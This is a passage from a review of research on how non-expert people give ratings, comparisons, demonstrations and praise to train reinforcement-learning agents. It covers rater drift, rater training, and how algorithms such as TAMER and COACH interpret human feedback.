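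White and colleagues mention the same risk, citing fatigue and limited attention, and leave it for future work. There is some evidence that people's reliability changes within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records of people who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved over the first few, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers had selected these cases, which were striking, so the cases show that such drift occurs but not that it is common. Because the photographs had right answers, the changes probably reflect attention more than a shifting standard.

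*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) comes closer to measuring a standard. People rated research ideas in two waves, and a language model tuned to the first wave's ratings helped select new AI-written ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but an unchanged, human-written control idea also scored 0.44 points higher the second time. When the researchers subtracted that rise, the apparent improvement disappeared (−0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way).

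The control took little effort and prevented a false conclusion. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) similarly recommends that people who label the mood of tweets relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch, as an early warning. It also advises reporting agreement for each batch, because a good overall figure can hide very poor final batches. Researchers training an agent could show people the same few reference clips every half hour. If someone who once rated a clip "good" now rates it "neutral", the researchers know that the person's standard has tightened and can adjust the later ratings or ask for the earlier ones again. However, people may remember a clip and repeat their old answer, so the check could miss some drift.

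A change of standard can be an improvement. A newcomer who has just worked out what a good stride looks like should rate differently from then on, and the early ratings are the ones to discard. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shifts in a person's state during the work could persist in the reward model and in the agent trained on it, but it only proposes ways to look for such shifts and doesn't measure them. How much drift affects agents trained by real newcomers is still unknown.

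### A standard that is steady but wrong

Reference clips can't reveal an error that never changes, such as the belief that good runners leap high.

R4's own analysis shows where the limit lies. Suppose a clip receives ratings that vary at random around an average μ. The expected loss for that clip is

(predicted rank − μ)² + variance of the ratings

The program can't change the variance, so it does best by matching the predicted rank to the average rating. Occasional mistakes then do little harm. If a fast run gets ratings of 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and a slow leap gets 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, the averages are 1.6 and 1.0. The fast run ranks higher, even though one of the leap's ratings was higher than two of the run's. But if the rater admires height, the run might average 0.8 and the leap 1.5, and R4 then learns that leaping is better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* states that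 the method recovers the true order unless the average ratings invert it.

Its experiment on noisy ratings doesn't test that case. The researchers raised or lowered some simulated ratings of a balancing task by one grade, with equal probability. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings altered as the older method did with 10% altered. R4 resisted these random errors impressively, but such errors mostly preserve the order of the average ratings.

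White and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it also learns from the grades a person gave and has nothing else to compare them with. R4 comes with a proof that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions it can settle on are exactly those that put differently graded clips in the rater's order. This means that a rater who applies the wrong standard without error is guaranteed to teach R4 the wrong thing.

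### Training the rater

Managers who rate staff also disagree about what "good" means, and employers have faced this problem for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. The most popular remedy is frame-of-reference training, which aims to replace each person's own standard with a shared one. A trainer explains each aspect of the job and describes what strong and weak performance look like. Trainees then rate an example, usually on video, and the trainer tells them how experts rated it and why.

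There is good evidence that the training works. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports two meta-analyses, which combine many earlier experiments. Woehr and Huffcutt found in 1994 that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, and a larger analysis in 2012 found an improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the older estimate, and about 69% on the newer one. The estimates may differ because of sample sizes, the number of results included or the way each analysis measured accuracy.

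The lower figure, from *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), is probably the safer guide because it draws on more than four times as many studies. Roch and colleagues also found that the training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the measures that improved most was differential accuracy, which is how closely a person's ratings rise and fall with the experts' from one employee to the next. This is encouraging for agent training, because a reward model can adjust for a rater who is too strict overall but not for one who ranks things in the wrong order.

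Warning people about typical mistakes, such as being too lenient, is less reliable. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that such warnings reduce the mistakes but can also make ratings less accurate, because someone who has learned to avoid high grades may withhold them from people who deserve them. In their experiment, 85 students watched videos of an office worker and rated the worker before training, after it and a month later. Students who received a combination of frame-of-reference training, warnings about bias and practice in observation came closest to the experts' ratings of the worker's main tasks. No training improved the students' ratings of how helpful the worker was to the organisation beyond those tasks.

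People may not need a full training session. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) printed definitions and examples of effective and ineffective behaviour on the rating form. In a laboratory test, people who used this form rated more accurately than an untrained group and about as accurately as people given frame-of-reference training. The examples also stay in view while people work, which could help them keep their standard consistent.

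However, *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of specialist handlers rating search dogs, concludes that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some handlers, who might benefit from discussing the levels and seeing examples. The same may be true for people rating Cheetah, because movement is hard to describe in words. A designer could place a sample clip beside each rating button for people to replay when they are unsure.

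These studies all measure accuracy against experts' ratings, and none of them used the ratings to train an agent. Someone therefore has to decide the right grades before the training begins. For Cheetah, the researchers can choose sample clips by speed, but the wearer of an exoskeleton would have to pick the examples of a comfortable gait.

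## Is it easier for a novice to rate one behaviour or to compare two?

A newcomer can compare two clips without first forming a standard, which is the usual argument for asking for preferences instead of ratings. But a preference can't show that both clips were bad, and comparing is hard when the two look alike.

Rating clips can give more information than comparing them, for the same amount of viewing. If a person watches ten clips and rates five good and five bad, each good clip ranks above each bad one, which puts 25 pairs in order. If the person instead watches the same ten clips as five pairs and picks the better clip in each, that orders only five pairs. But if the person's standard shifts halfway through the ratings, some of the 25 orderings will be wrong.

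Teachers who are better at the task than the agent can also correct its movement or demonstrate the whole task. *Understanding the Relationship Between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui et al., 2021) found little discussion of how such forms of feedback compare. The experiments that do compare them have produced conflicting results.

### Stars against pairs

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had 30 people with little experience of robots teach a real humanoid robot, Pepper, to play cup-and-ball. Pepper had to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup attached to its hand, starting from a demonstrated movement that missed the cup. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to give each attempt one to five stars or to watch two attempts and choose the better one. They deliberately didn't show participants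 a successful catch beforehand or explain how the program used their feedback. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

The robot learned faster from comparisons than from star ratings, but the two kinds of feedback went to different learning algorithms. The star-rating program changed the movement only after ten ratings, while the comparison program adopted the chosen movement after every pair. To find out whether the algorithms explained the difference, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup, and ran each program 30 times.

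| Source of feedback | Average attempt of first catch | Attempts that were catches |
|---|---|---|
| People giving stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People choosing from pairs | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, single attempts | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, pairs | 27.9 | 19% |

When cameras gave the feedback, the program for single attempts produced the larger share of catches, and the difference in the first catch was not significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were better at comparing. This is good evidence, but the cameras gave the single-attempt program exact distances, while people could give it only one of five ratings. Some of the drop from 25% to 18% may come from that rounding, which would also affect an expert's ratings.

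The interviews suggest that shifting standards also hurt the ratings somewhat. Many raters gave high marks at first when the ball came near the rim, then saved them for catches once they had seen one. The paper reports ten such people in one place, but only six who changed strategy in another. Nobody who compared pairs reported a change. A person who has never seen a catch can't know what to reserve the fifth star for. If they give ten misses one star each, the ratings don't show which miss was closest, although the same person could easily pick the closer of two.

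Participants didn't find comparing two behaviours any easier than rating one. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in enjoyment, workload or usability, and teaching took about seven minutes either way. Three people complained that the paired movements were too similar, and six said they were unsure of their choices.

### Which form feels hardest?

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured the effort of giving four forms of feedback. Half of their 144 online participants worked with a simulated lunar lander, which had to land upright between two flags, and the other half with one-word captions for photographs. Everyone used all four forms, and before each one they received instructions, an example of a good response and some practice.

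In the lander task, participants flew the lander themselves with four keys ("showing"), gave one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down ("categorizing"), chose the better of two flights ("sorting"), or marked the best part of a flight with a slider ("evaluating"). People rated evaluating as the most demanding form in both tasks, and it took them the longest. Evaluating here means finding the best moment in a clip, so this result doesn't show that ordinary rating, which is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is the most demanding.

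People found it harder to choose between two flights than to give one a thumbs up or down. Choosing also took longer than either rating a flight or flying the lander, and left people less confident in their answers. Even so, they ranked flying first, comparing second and rating third. For captions, they ranked rating first, comparing second and typing their own caption third.

The study also tested effort more objectively by asking participants to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. A slower press was meant to indicate a heavier mental load. In the caption task, people pressed fastest while evaluating, which they had called the hardest form, so it is unclear how far to trust either measure. Koppol and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the answers, so they can't rule out that people enjoyed flying the lander but gave poor demonstrations.

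### What a capable teacher could get from each form

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents, but only with simulated teachers. In ten tasks, including Cheetah and highway driving, they generated 10,000 examples of each of six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, preferences, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar moments, and preferences between such groups.

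Other types of feedback matched or beat preferences between clips across the tasks. Scores for groups of similar moments generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on the Swimmer task. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and on preferences lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on group scores. They say their results challenge the presumed superiority of comparisons.

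These simulated teachers had none of a novice's main difficulties. The program that gave ratings knew the range of behaviour in advance, from early attempts to expert ones, and divided it into ten equal bands. The researchers left out pairs of clips with nearly equal scores and took the demonstrations from fully trained agents. The experiment therefore shows that ratings can contain enough information to train a good agent, but not that a novice can give such ratings.

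### Why the results conflict

In White and colleagues' study, novices found rating faster and less demanding than comparing, and the best of them trained better agents with ratings. The cup-and-ball result was the opposite, and differences between the clips may explain much of the disagreement. Two Cheetah clips often look nearly identical. In the cup-and-ball study, the two attempts in each pair differed from the current movement in opposite directions, because the program added a random change to make one and subtracted the same change to make the other. People could also see how far the ball was from the cup in each attempt and compare those distances.

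The clips also differed in whether they showed a complete attempt. The cup-and-ball and lunar lander clips did, but a Cheetah clip is a slice of a longer run with no natural end. The rules of the lander task define success, which makes a thumbs-up easy to give, and Koppol and colleagues showed equal numbers of successful and failed flights.

What people had already seen probably mattered most. Ratings worked well for White and colleagues, who gave newcomers a standard by showing them good and bad movement before asking for ratings on a two-point scale. They worked badly for the cup-and-ball raters, who had five grades, had never seen a catch and had to invent their own standard. No experiment has varied both the briefing and the form of feedback, so this after-the-fact explanation remains untested.

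### Choosing pairs a person can tell apart

Even people who know a task find similar clips hard to compare. In *S-EPOA* (2024), Mu, Luan and colleagues judged 60 pairs of clips at each of several differences in score. They agreed with the hidden reward function less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, as did the researchers who served as judges for *STAIR* (2025) and *CLARIFY* (2025). In *DAPPER* (2025), participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough.

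Unfortunately, programs often select pairs of similar clips. A common method trains several reward models and asks the person to compare the pair on which the models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues show that this favours similar clips because, when two clips have nearly equal returns, small errors in the models are enough to change which one each model scores higher.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best, an efficient-looking question is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer would rule out half the range. But nobody can see the difference. Their method chooses the question with the highest value of

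information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the user wanting a slow arm or a fast one. It can't predict the answer to either question below, so its uncertainty is 1 bit for both. If the question compares speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, the user chooses the one closer to their wishes 52% of the time. The user's uncertainty is then 0.999 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 bits. If the speeds are 2 and 8, the user chooses correctly 95% of the time, which lowers their uncertainty to 0.29 bits and raises the gain to 0.71. An older method, which selects questions to eliminate as many candidate goals as possible, rates these two questions equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it also rates a comparison of two identical movements as ideal.

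Fifteen people then tried both methods in two simulations, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question. People found the new method's questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned with the new method.

However, the program calculates which comparisons are easy from a formula for how people choose, and the formula assumes that they understand what they see. In Mountain Car, a clip of the car rolling back to gather speed is much more valuable than a clip of it pushing uselessly against the hill, so the program would predict an easy, confident answer. Someone who knows only the goal might well answer easily and confidently but choose the wrong clip.

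### "About equal", "can't tell" and skipped questions

People who can't choose between two clips don't have to guess if they can answer "equal" or "can't tell", but what the program learns depends on which answer they give. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests with simulated teachers, follows Christiano and colleagues in discarding "can't tell" answers and counting "equal" as half a vote for each clip. Counting "equal" this way moves the clips' predicted returns closer together. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still follows the same rule.

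An "about equal" answer is useful information. Bıyık and colleagues model it using the smallest difference a person can perceive. With their setting, the model gives a 46% chance of "about equal" when two clips have the same return, and 10% when their returns differ by 3. Adding this option reduced wrong answers from simulated teachers. In three of four tasks, the program also learned faster when it used the "about equal" answers than when it discarded them.

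*Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead discouraged its five volunteers from answering "equal" and showed them each clip's score to help with close calls. In one kind of comparison, most still chose the lower-scoring clip, because a movement can score well but look clumsy. But when unsure volunteers follow the score, their answers add nothing to the reward function, and a real task without a reward function has no score to show.

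Skipping is riskier because the missing answers may follow a pattern. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) points out that the simulated teacher in *B-Pref* skips when both clips are poor, but it removes answers at random in its own tests. Random gaps mostly cause delays. If a teacher skips every pair of poor clips, the program doesn't learn that both were bad, as it would from two low ratings. This matters most early in training, when nearly all the clips are poor.

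Suppose a newcomer to Mountain Car judges clips near the flag and skips the confusing ones in the valley. The answers may all be correct, but they all favour moving right. A reward model trained on them may well extend that rule to the valley and penalise the car for rolling back, as it might if the newcomer had judged the valley clips wrongly. A skip button also doesn't help when people misunderstand a clip without realising it. Separate buttons for "both bad", "too similar" and "I don't understand this" would at least show the designer what kind of help people need, but none of these studies measured whether novices skip more often where they lack knowledge.

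### Matching the form to the gap

The cup-and-ball study favours comparing complete, clearly different attempts when the person doesn't yet know how good or bad the agent can get. Seeing more behaviours at once might teach them that range faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people compared behaviours both in pairs and in groups shown on one screen. They found pairs easier to use, but most gave more preferences with groups, with slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%). All ten had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, so this is only weak evidence about novices.

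Once people have seen good and bad examples, rating clips on a scale with a few grades makes better use of their time than comparing pairs, especially if the clips look alike. White and colleagues' results support this, though their study group was small.

Demonstrations suit people who can do the task but find it hard to judge fragments of it. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people could use both judgements and demonstrations to teach a simulated arm. They tended to give judgements earlier, perhaps because they wanted to start with something easier. A designer can use more than one form of teaching. *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning* (2024) reports that combining forms improved both the robot's learning and usability, and *MAVRL* (2026) gives a method for fitting one reward function to several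 forms together.

Some people can see what is wrong but can't demonstrate anything better. They may do best by giving feedback in words, such as asking a kitchen robot to cut larger slices. Bıyık reports that learning from such comments took almost half as long as learning from comparisons between two movements, because people had to watch only one movement before responding.

Neither ratings nor comparisons make up for a false belief about how the environment works, such as the idea that the car in Mountain Car should never roll backwards.

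## What must a teacher know about how the agent learns?

A teacher who knows that the car in Mountain Car has to roll backwards can still teach it badly by misjudging what the approval key does. Suppose the car makes a roll that gathers almost no speed, and the teacher presses the key to mean "good try". The program counts the key press as evidence that such rolls are good.

### Praise, hints and rewards

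Thomaz and colleagues watched people make this kind of mistake on a task that most adults understand. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers could only send green messages for approval and red ones for disapproval, and the program treated each message as a reward between −1 and 1 for what had just happened.

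On average, 69.8% of the messages were approving. Most people already approved more often than they disapproved in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate the robot, and several participants said they believed it would learn better from positive messages. People may also have stopped disapproving because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. Knox, Glass and colleagues found the same preference for praise in *How humans teach agents*, where students trained a program to play Tetris.

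Sophie's teachers also tried to give hints. They could attach a message to an object by clicking on it, and the instructions clearly described all messages as feedback. Even so, 15 of the 18 attached a reward to the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie, which only makes sense as a suggestion to pick it up. The program ignored which object they had clicked and credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, even if she had just put down the spoon she needed.

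Even praise for correct moves can do harm, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Suppose an agent is one step from its destination, where it will get a reward of 5 and the attempt will end. The teacher also gives 1 for every step towards the destination and nothing for a step away. The agent can step back and forth forever, collecting 1 every two moves. If the program discounts rewards by 1% for each move of delay, this loop is worth about 50, ten times the reward for arriving, so the agent learns never to finish.

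Sophie's teachers mostly overcame their misunderstandings, and all but one succeeded. They could train for as long as they liked, and they revised their ideas about the robot as they watched it. Many stopped attaching messages to objects once they noticed that it made no difference. They also sent more messages per action as the session went on, because they realised their feedback was helping. But early rewards help Sophie's algorithm more than later ones, and the robot's progress only becomes visible when it starts again after a failure, so people had the least evidence that their feedback worked during the period when it was most useful. The teachers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, and complete beginners might take longer to work out how the robot learns.

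### Praise for getting better

A teacher may also be judging the agent's progress when the program treats feedback as a judgment of the action itself. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

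After each step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. A script controlled the dog's behaviour, so it learned nothing from this feedback. The dog walked to the goal twice at its supposed level (bad, alright or good), and on the third walk it always took the detour. The first step of that walk was the same for everyone, but participants gave it 9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright all along, and −10.8 if it had been good.

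Whether the feedback was positive or negative thus depended on what the dog had done before. But the dog that was alright throughout and the dog that had got worse both received negative feedback, with no significant difference between them. If participants had been judging improvement alone, they would have given the unchanging dog about zero for a step it always took, and the dog that had got worse the harshest feedback. Perhaps the unchanging dog's trainers had lost patience after two walks in which their feedback achieved nothing.

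MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, for teachers who reward improvement. It assumes that feedback estimates the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as it currently does. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as it currently does from state s onward. The starred versions in the definition of regret assume the best possible behaviour from then on, rather than the agent's current behaviour.

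An example adapted from MacGlashan and colleagues shows how a teacher might praise an action early and ignore it later. Suppose a dog makes a single choice between three routes. Crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 8.

| Dog's current habits | V | Feedback for the detour | Feedback for the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 90%, detour 10% | 0.6 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
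| Detour 100% | 6.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Detour 10%, shortest route 90% | 7.8 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

The teacher praises the detour while the dog is bad at the task, gives no feedback once the detour has become a habit, and mildly punishes it when the dog usually does better, even though the value of the detour never changes.

COACH uses the feedback directly to adjust the agent's policy. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and stronger feedback has a larger effect. Zero feedback changes nothing, so a teacher can stop giving feedback without undoing what the agent has learned. The program also applies feedback to what the agent did slightly earlier, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.

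TAMER, the key-press method described earlier, handles fading praise badly because it learns to predict how much feedback an action will get. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot, which they trained to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. If the program predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and once that fell below 3, the program would choose to move. The reward was for the right action but discouraged it because it was smaller than predicted. One of the researchers did the training and set up the scenario to expose this flaw, so it doesn't show how often ordinary teachers would run into it.

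Comparing behaviours avoids part of this problem. In the table, the feedback for the detour is always 2 lower than for the shortest route, whatever the dog's habits. A person who compares the two routes from the same starting point can therefore give the same answer at every stage of training.

### The same knowledge, three ways of giving feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared algorithms using simulated teachers on a larger version of the dog's map. The teachers all knew the task perfectly and differed only in how they turned that knowledge into feedback. The researchers ran each combination 99 times. One of the algorithms was Q-learning, the standard method that Sophie used.

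| What the simulated teacher gave feedback on | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal or a forbidden square | Learned well | Could fail | Learned poorly unless feedback also reached earlier moves |
| Whether each action was correct | Learned poorly | Learned best | Learned well |
| Improvement on current behaviour | Mostly slow, with 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

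No algorithm was best with every teacher. When the teacher praised correct actions, Q-learning failed because it learned to avoid ending the attempt, as in the example of stepping back and forth. All of these teachers understood the task completely, so an agent's failure doesn't show that its teacher misunderstood it.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH, which seemed the most tolerant of the three, can end up with poor behaviour whether the teacher gives ordinary rewards, says whether an action was right or judges improvement. The paper proposes a variant, E-COACH, that provably converges with all three types of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the original COACH to deep neural networks. Neither version fully accommodates teachers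 like Sophie's, who used one channel for rewards, hints and encouragement.

### When the learner shows what it has understood

If people's ideas about the learner cause the trouble, the learner could show them what it has learned. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 87 people online. Participants taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins by demonstrating the task, not by judging the learner's behaviour. Objects in the inner ring went into the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring went into the bin of the same shape. Everyone practised and passed a quiz on these rules, so they knew the task, but they didn't know what the learner had already inferred.

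Each person taught twice. In the first round, the learner gave no sign of what it had learned. In the second, it moved towards the bin it predicted the person would choose before the object went to the correct one. The learner also varied between participants. One version started with no particular expectations, another strongly expected everything to go into the nearest bin, and a third couldn't take shape into account, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

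When teachers saw the guesses of the learner that expected objects to go in the nearest bin, they noticed its mistaken belief and demonstrated more objects from the outer ring, and the learner sorted more accurately. Seeing guesses did not change the accuracy of the learner without expectations, but it helped teachers estimate more accurately what that learner knew.

The learner that couldn't use shape did worse when it showed its guesses. Its teachers saw it fail on the outer ring and kept demonstrating the rule for it, using more examples than before. The extra examples may have disturbed the rule it could learn. But these teachers ended with a more realistic view of what the learner could do. A non-expert who sees that an agent is wrong can't tell from that alone whether it needs more teaching or lacks the information to learn.

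Because the round with visible guesses always came second, some of the improvement could be due to practice. But practice alone can't easily explain why the results went in different directions for different learners.

The researchers then replaced the virtual learner with a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected. They didn't explain the gaze to the 17 students who taught the robot, and only nine understood it. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to acknowledge the lesson. The gaze improved the robot's learning only when its teacher was one of the nine who understood it. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. Giving the students a sentence of explanation might have helped more than adding a subtler movement.

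A learner's mistakes also change how people teach. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos it added the right ingredient. In the other four it missed a cup, spilled onions, poured from an empty cup or added dishwasher pods. One group of 32 people could label behaviour as good or bad, or choose a correction such as "move to left". Another group of 30 typed feedback in their own words. Both groups marked which part of the video their feedback applied to.

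The first group tended to choose a label after successes and a correction after errors. Both groups marked shorter stretches of video when the robot made a mistake. The group that typed also wrote more after errors. Only the first group took longer to respond.

The dishwasher pods were an exception. People rated this error the worst, but used the plain "bad" label for it more often than for the other errors. One explained that the problem was a missing concept, not the robot's movements. The label makes sense for a human pupil, who would know what was wrong with the salad. But a program that applies "bad" to every movement in the marked stretch would also learn to avoid reaching, grasping and pouring, all of which the robot had done correctly.

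Here too, one person offered encouragement, writing "you'll get it next time" after the robot failed to pick up the tomatoes. Many others described the error without saying how to fix it. Because the videos were prerecorded and no agent learned from the comments, the study shows how people respond to errors but not how much their responses would help.

An agent could also be designed to influence its teacher. In one of their Tetris experiments, Knox, Glass and colleagues had the program choose worse moves whenever its trainer gave less feedback. Among all participants, this didn't significantly increase the amount of feedback, and the agents learned less than those that always chose the move they rated best. Among the successful trainers, the worse moves seemed to attract more feedback, but the agents still learned no better. The extra feedback may have been about bad moves and taught the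 program little about choosing among good ones, or the trainers may have become frustrated.

### Teaching people the program's rule

A designer can also change people's habits instead of building a program around them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game, where they wanted people's choices between clips to follow the score that the program assumes, either partial return or regret. They counted answers only from people who had learned the rules and passed the quiz, so differences between the groups should come from how people used their knowledge.

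The simplest intervention was to print the score beside each clip without telling participants to use it. Everyone, including the comparison group, had already seen both kinds of score while practising, so the groups differed only in whether they could see a score while making their choices.

The researchers also trained people to work out a score for themselves. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the partial return. Another learned to add to this the "biggest possible score increase" from the van's final square, which gives the "biggest possible final score". In the earlier example, the van that collects two coins while driving away from its destination has a score of −1 and can still earn 42, for a total of 41. The van that drives towards its destination has a score of −3 and can still earn 48, for a total of 45. Both start from the same square, so choosing the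 higher total is the same as choosing the lower regret. A further experiment gave people the same training and tested them on the spaceship game.

The lightest intervention changed only the question, in both the ordinary game and the version with random tunnels. The comparison groups saw "Which path do you prefer?" instead of the leading questions described earlier. The researchers chose the leading questions for the ordinary game by voting among themselves.

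The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the intended score, first without and then with the intervention. The significance test concerns how well the corresponding preference formula predicted people's choices.

| Intervention | Intended score | People with / without it | Agreement with score | Shift in choices | Resulting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
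| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Significant (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | None | Better |
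| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Significant (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Not significant | Better |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Not significant | Better |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

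To assess the agents, the researchers divided each group's answers into sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set and counted how often it produced near-optimal driving. They judged the differences by looking at the curves, without a significance test. The last column is therefore weaker evidence than the column on people's choices, particularly for groups of only nine or ten people.

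Showing the score had a strong effect, but it isn't practical for real tasks, which have no known reward function from which to calculate the score. Even when the score was on the screen, about a quarter of the choices didn't match it.

### Two instructive failures

Training people to use partial return in the delivery game led to worse agents, probably because the preference formula uses only the difference between two totals. Suppose two three-move clips score −3 and −1. If the program adds 2 to the reward for every move, the clips score 3 and 5. The difference is still 2, so people's answers fit both sets of rewards equally well. But each ordinary move now scores 1 instead of −1, so the van may get the highest total by driving around forever.

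Clips that end early can settle the matter, because a one-move clip gets the extra 2 once and a three-move clip gets it three times, which changes the gap between them. The researchers suspected that their randomly generated clips included too few useful endings, so they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early and had a simulated teacher answer according to partial return. Near-optimal driving then became more common in every group when the program learned from partial return. The trained participants had done what the researchers asked, and answering more carefully would not have made up for the missing comparisons.

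The paper concludes that all the training led to better reward functions, which contradicts its result for partial return in the delivery game.

The other failure was that regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect fatigue, but that may not be the whole explanation, because participants rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on average, on a scale where 7 means very difficult. They felt less able to calculate their score than people trained on partial return. An ordinary move now lowered the score by 5 instead of 1, and crossing an asteroid field lowered it by 15, so they had to relearn what the ship could still earn from each square. The resulting agents did better even though people's choices had not moved measurably closer to regret. This is hard to explain and may be chance, given groups of ten.

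### Should the program adapt, or the person?

The delivery game allows a rough comparison of the two strategies. Without special training, people's choices agreed with partial return 53.7% of the time and with regret 68.8% of the time. Switching from partial return to regret therefore improves agreement by about 15 percentage points without asking anything more of the teacher. Training people to follow regret adds about 7 points, but judging by the payments, it also doubled the session from about 15 minutes to 30. For this game, designers should choose a suitable formula before they consider training teachers.

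Adapting the program suits someone who wants to teach a household robot for ten minutes and won't sit through a lesson. They can react naturally, but the program must still interpret their reactions correctly. COACH also requires them to know roughly how the agent currently behaves, which they can learn only by watching it. Someone who joins halfway through, or sees shuffled clips from different stages of training, may not know what counts as an improvement.

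Training the person makes more sense for paid annotators who will give thousands of judgements, because fifteen minutes of training is a small part of their work. They have to learn a rule and follow it even when they would naturally judge differently. The training also depends on the designer choosing a good rule, since annotators cannot know that partial return will fail with a certain set of clips.

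With either strategy, knowing a few facts about the program would prevent several of the misunderstandings in these studies. The teacher should know whether feedback applies to the last action or a longer stretch, whether the program can use hints, and whether silence means "carry on" or nothing. They should also know whether to judge an action by the final goal or by the agent's usual behaviour. It also helps to know that the agent may not visibly react to feedback right away. The teacher doesn't need to understand the mathematics, but the designer has to know the answers, which differ between TAMER, COACH and a reward model trained on ratings.

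### Does the training change what people value?

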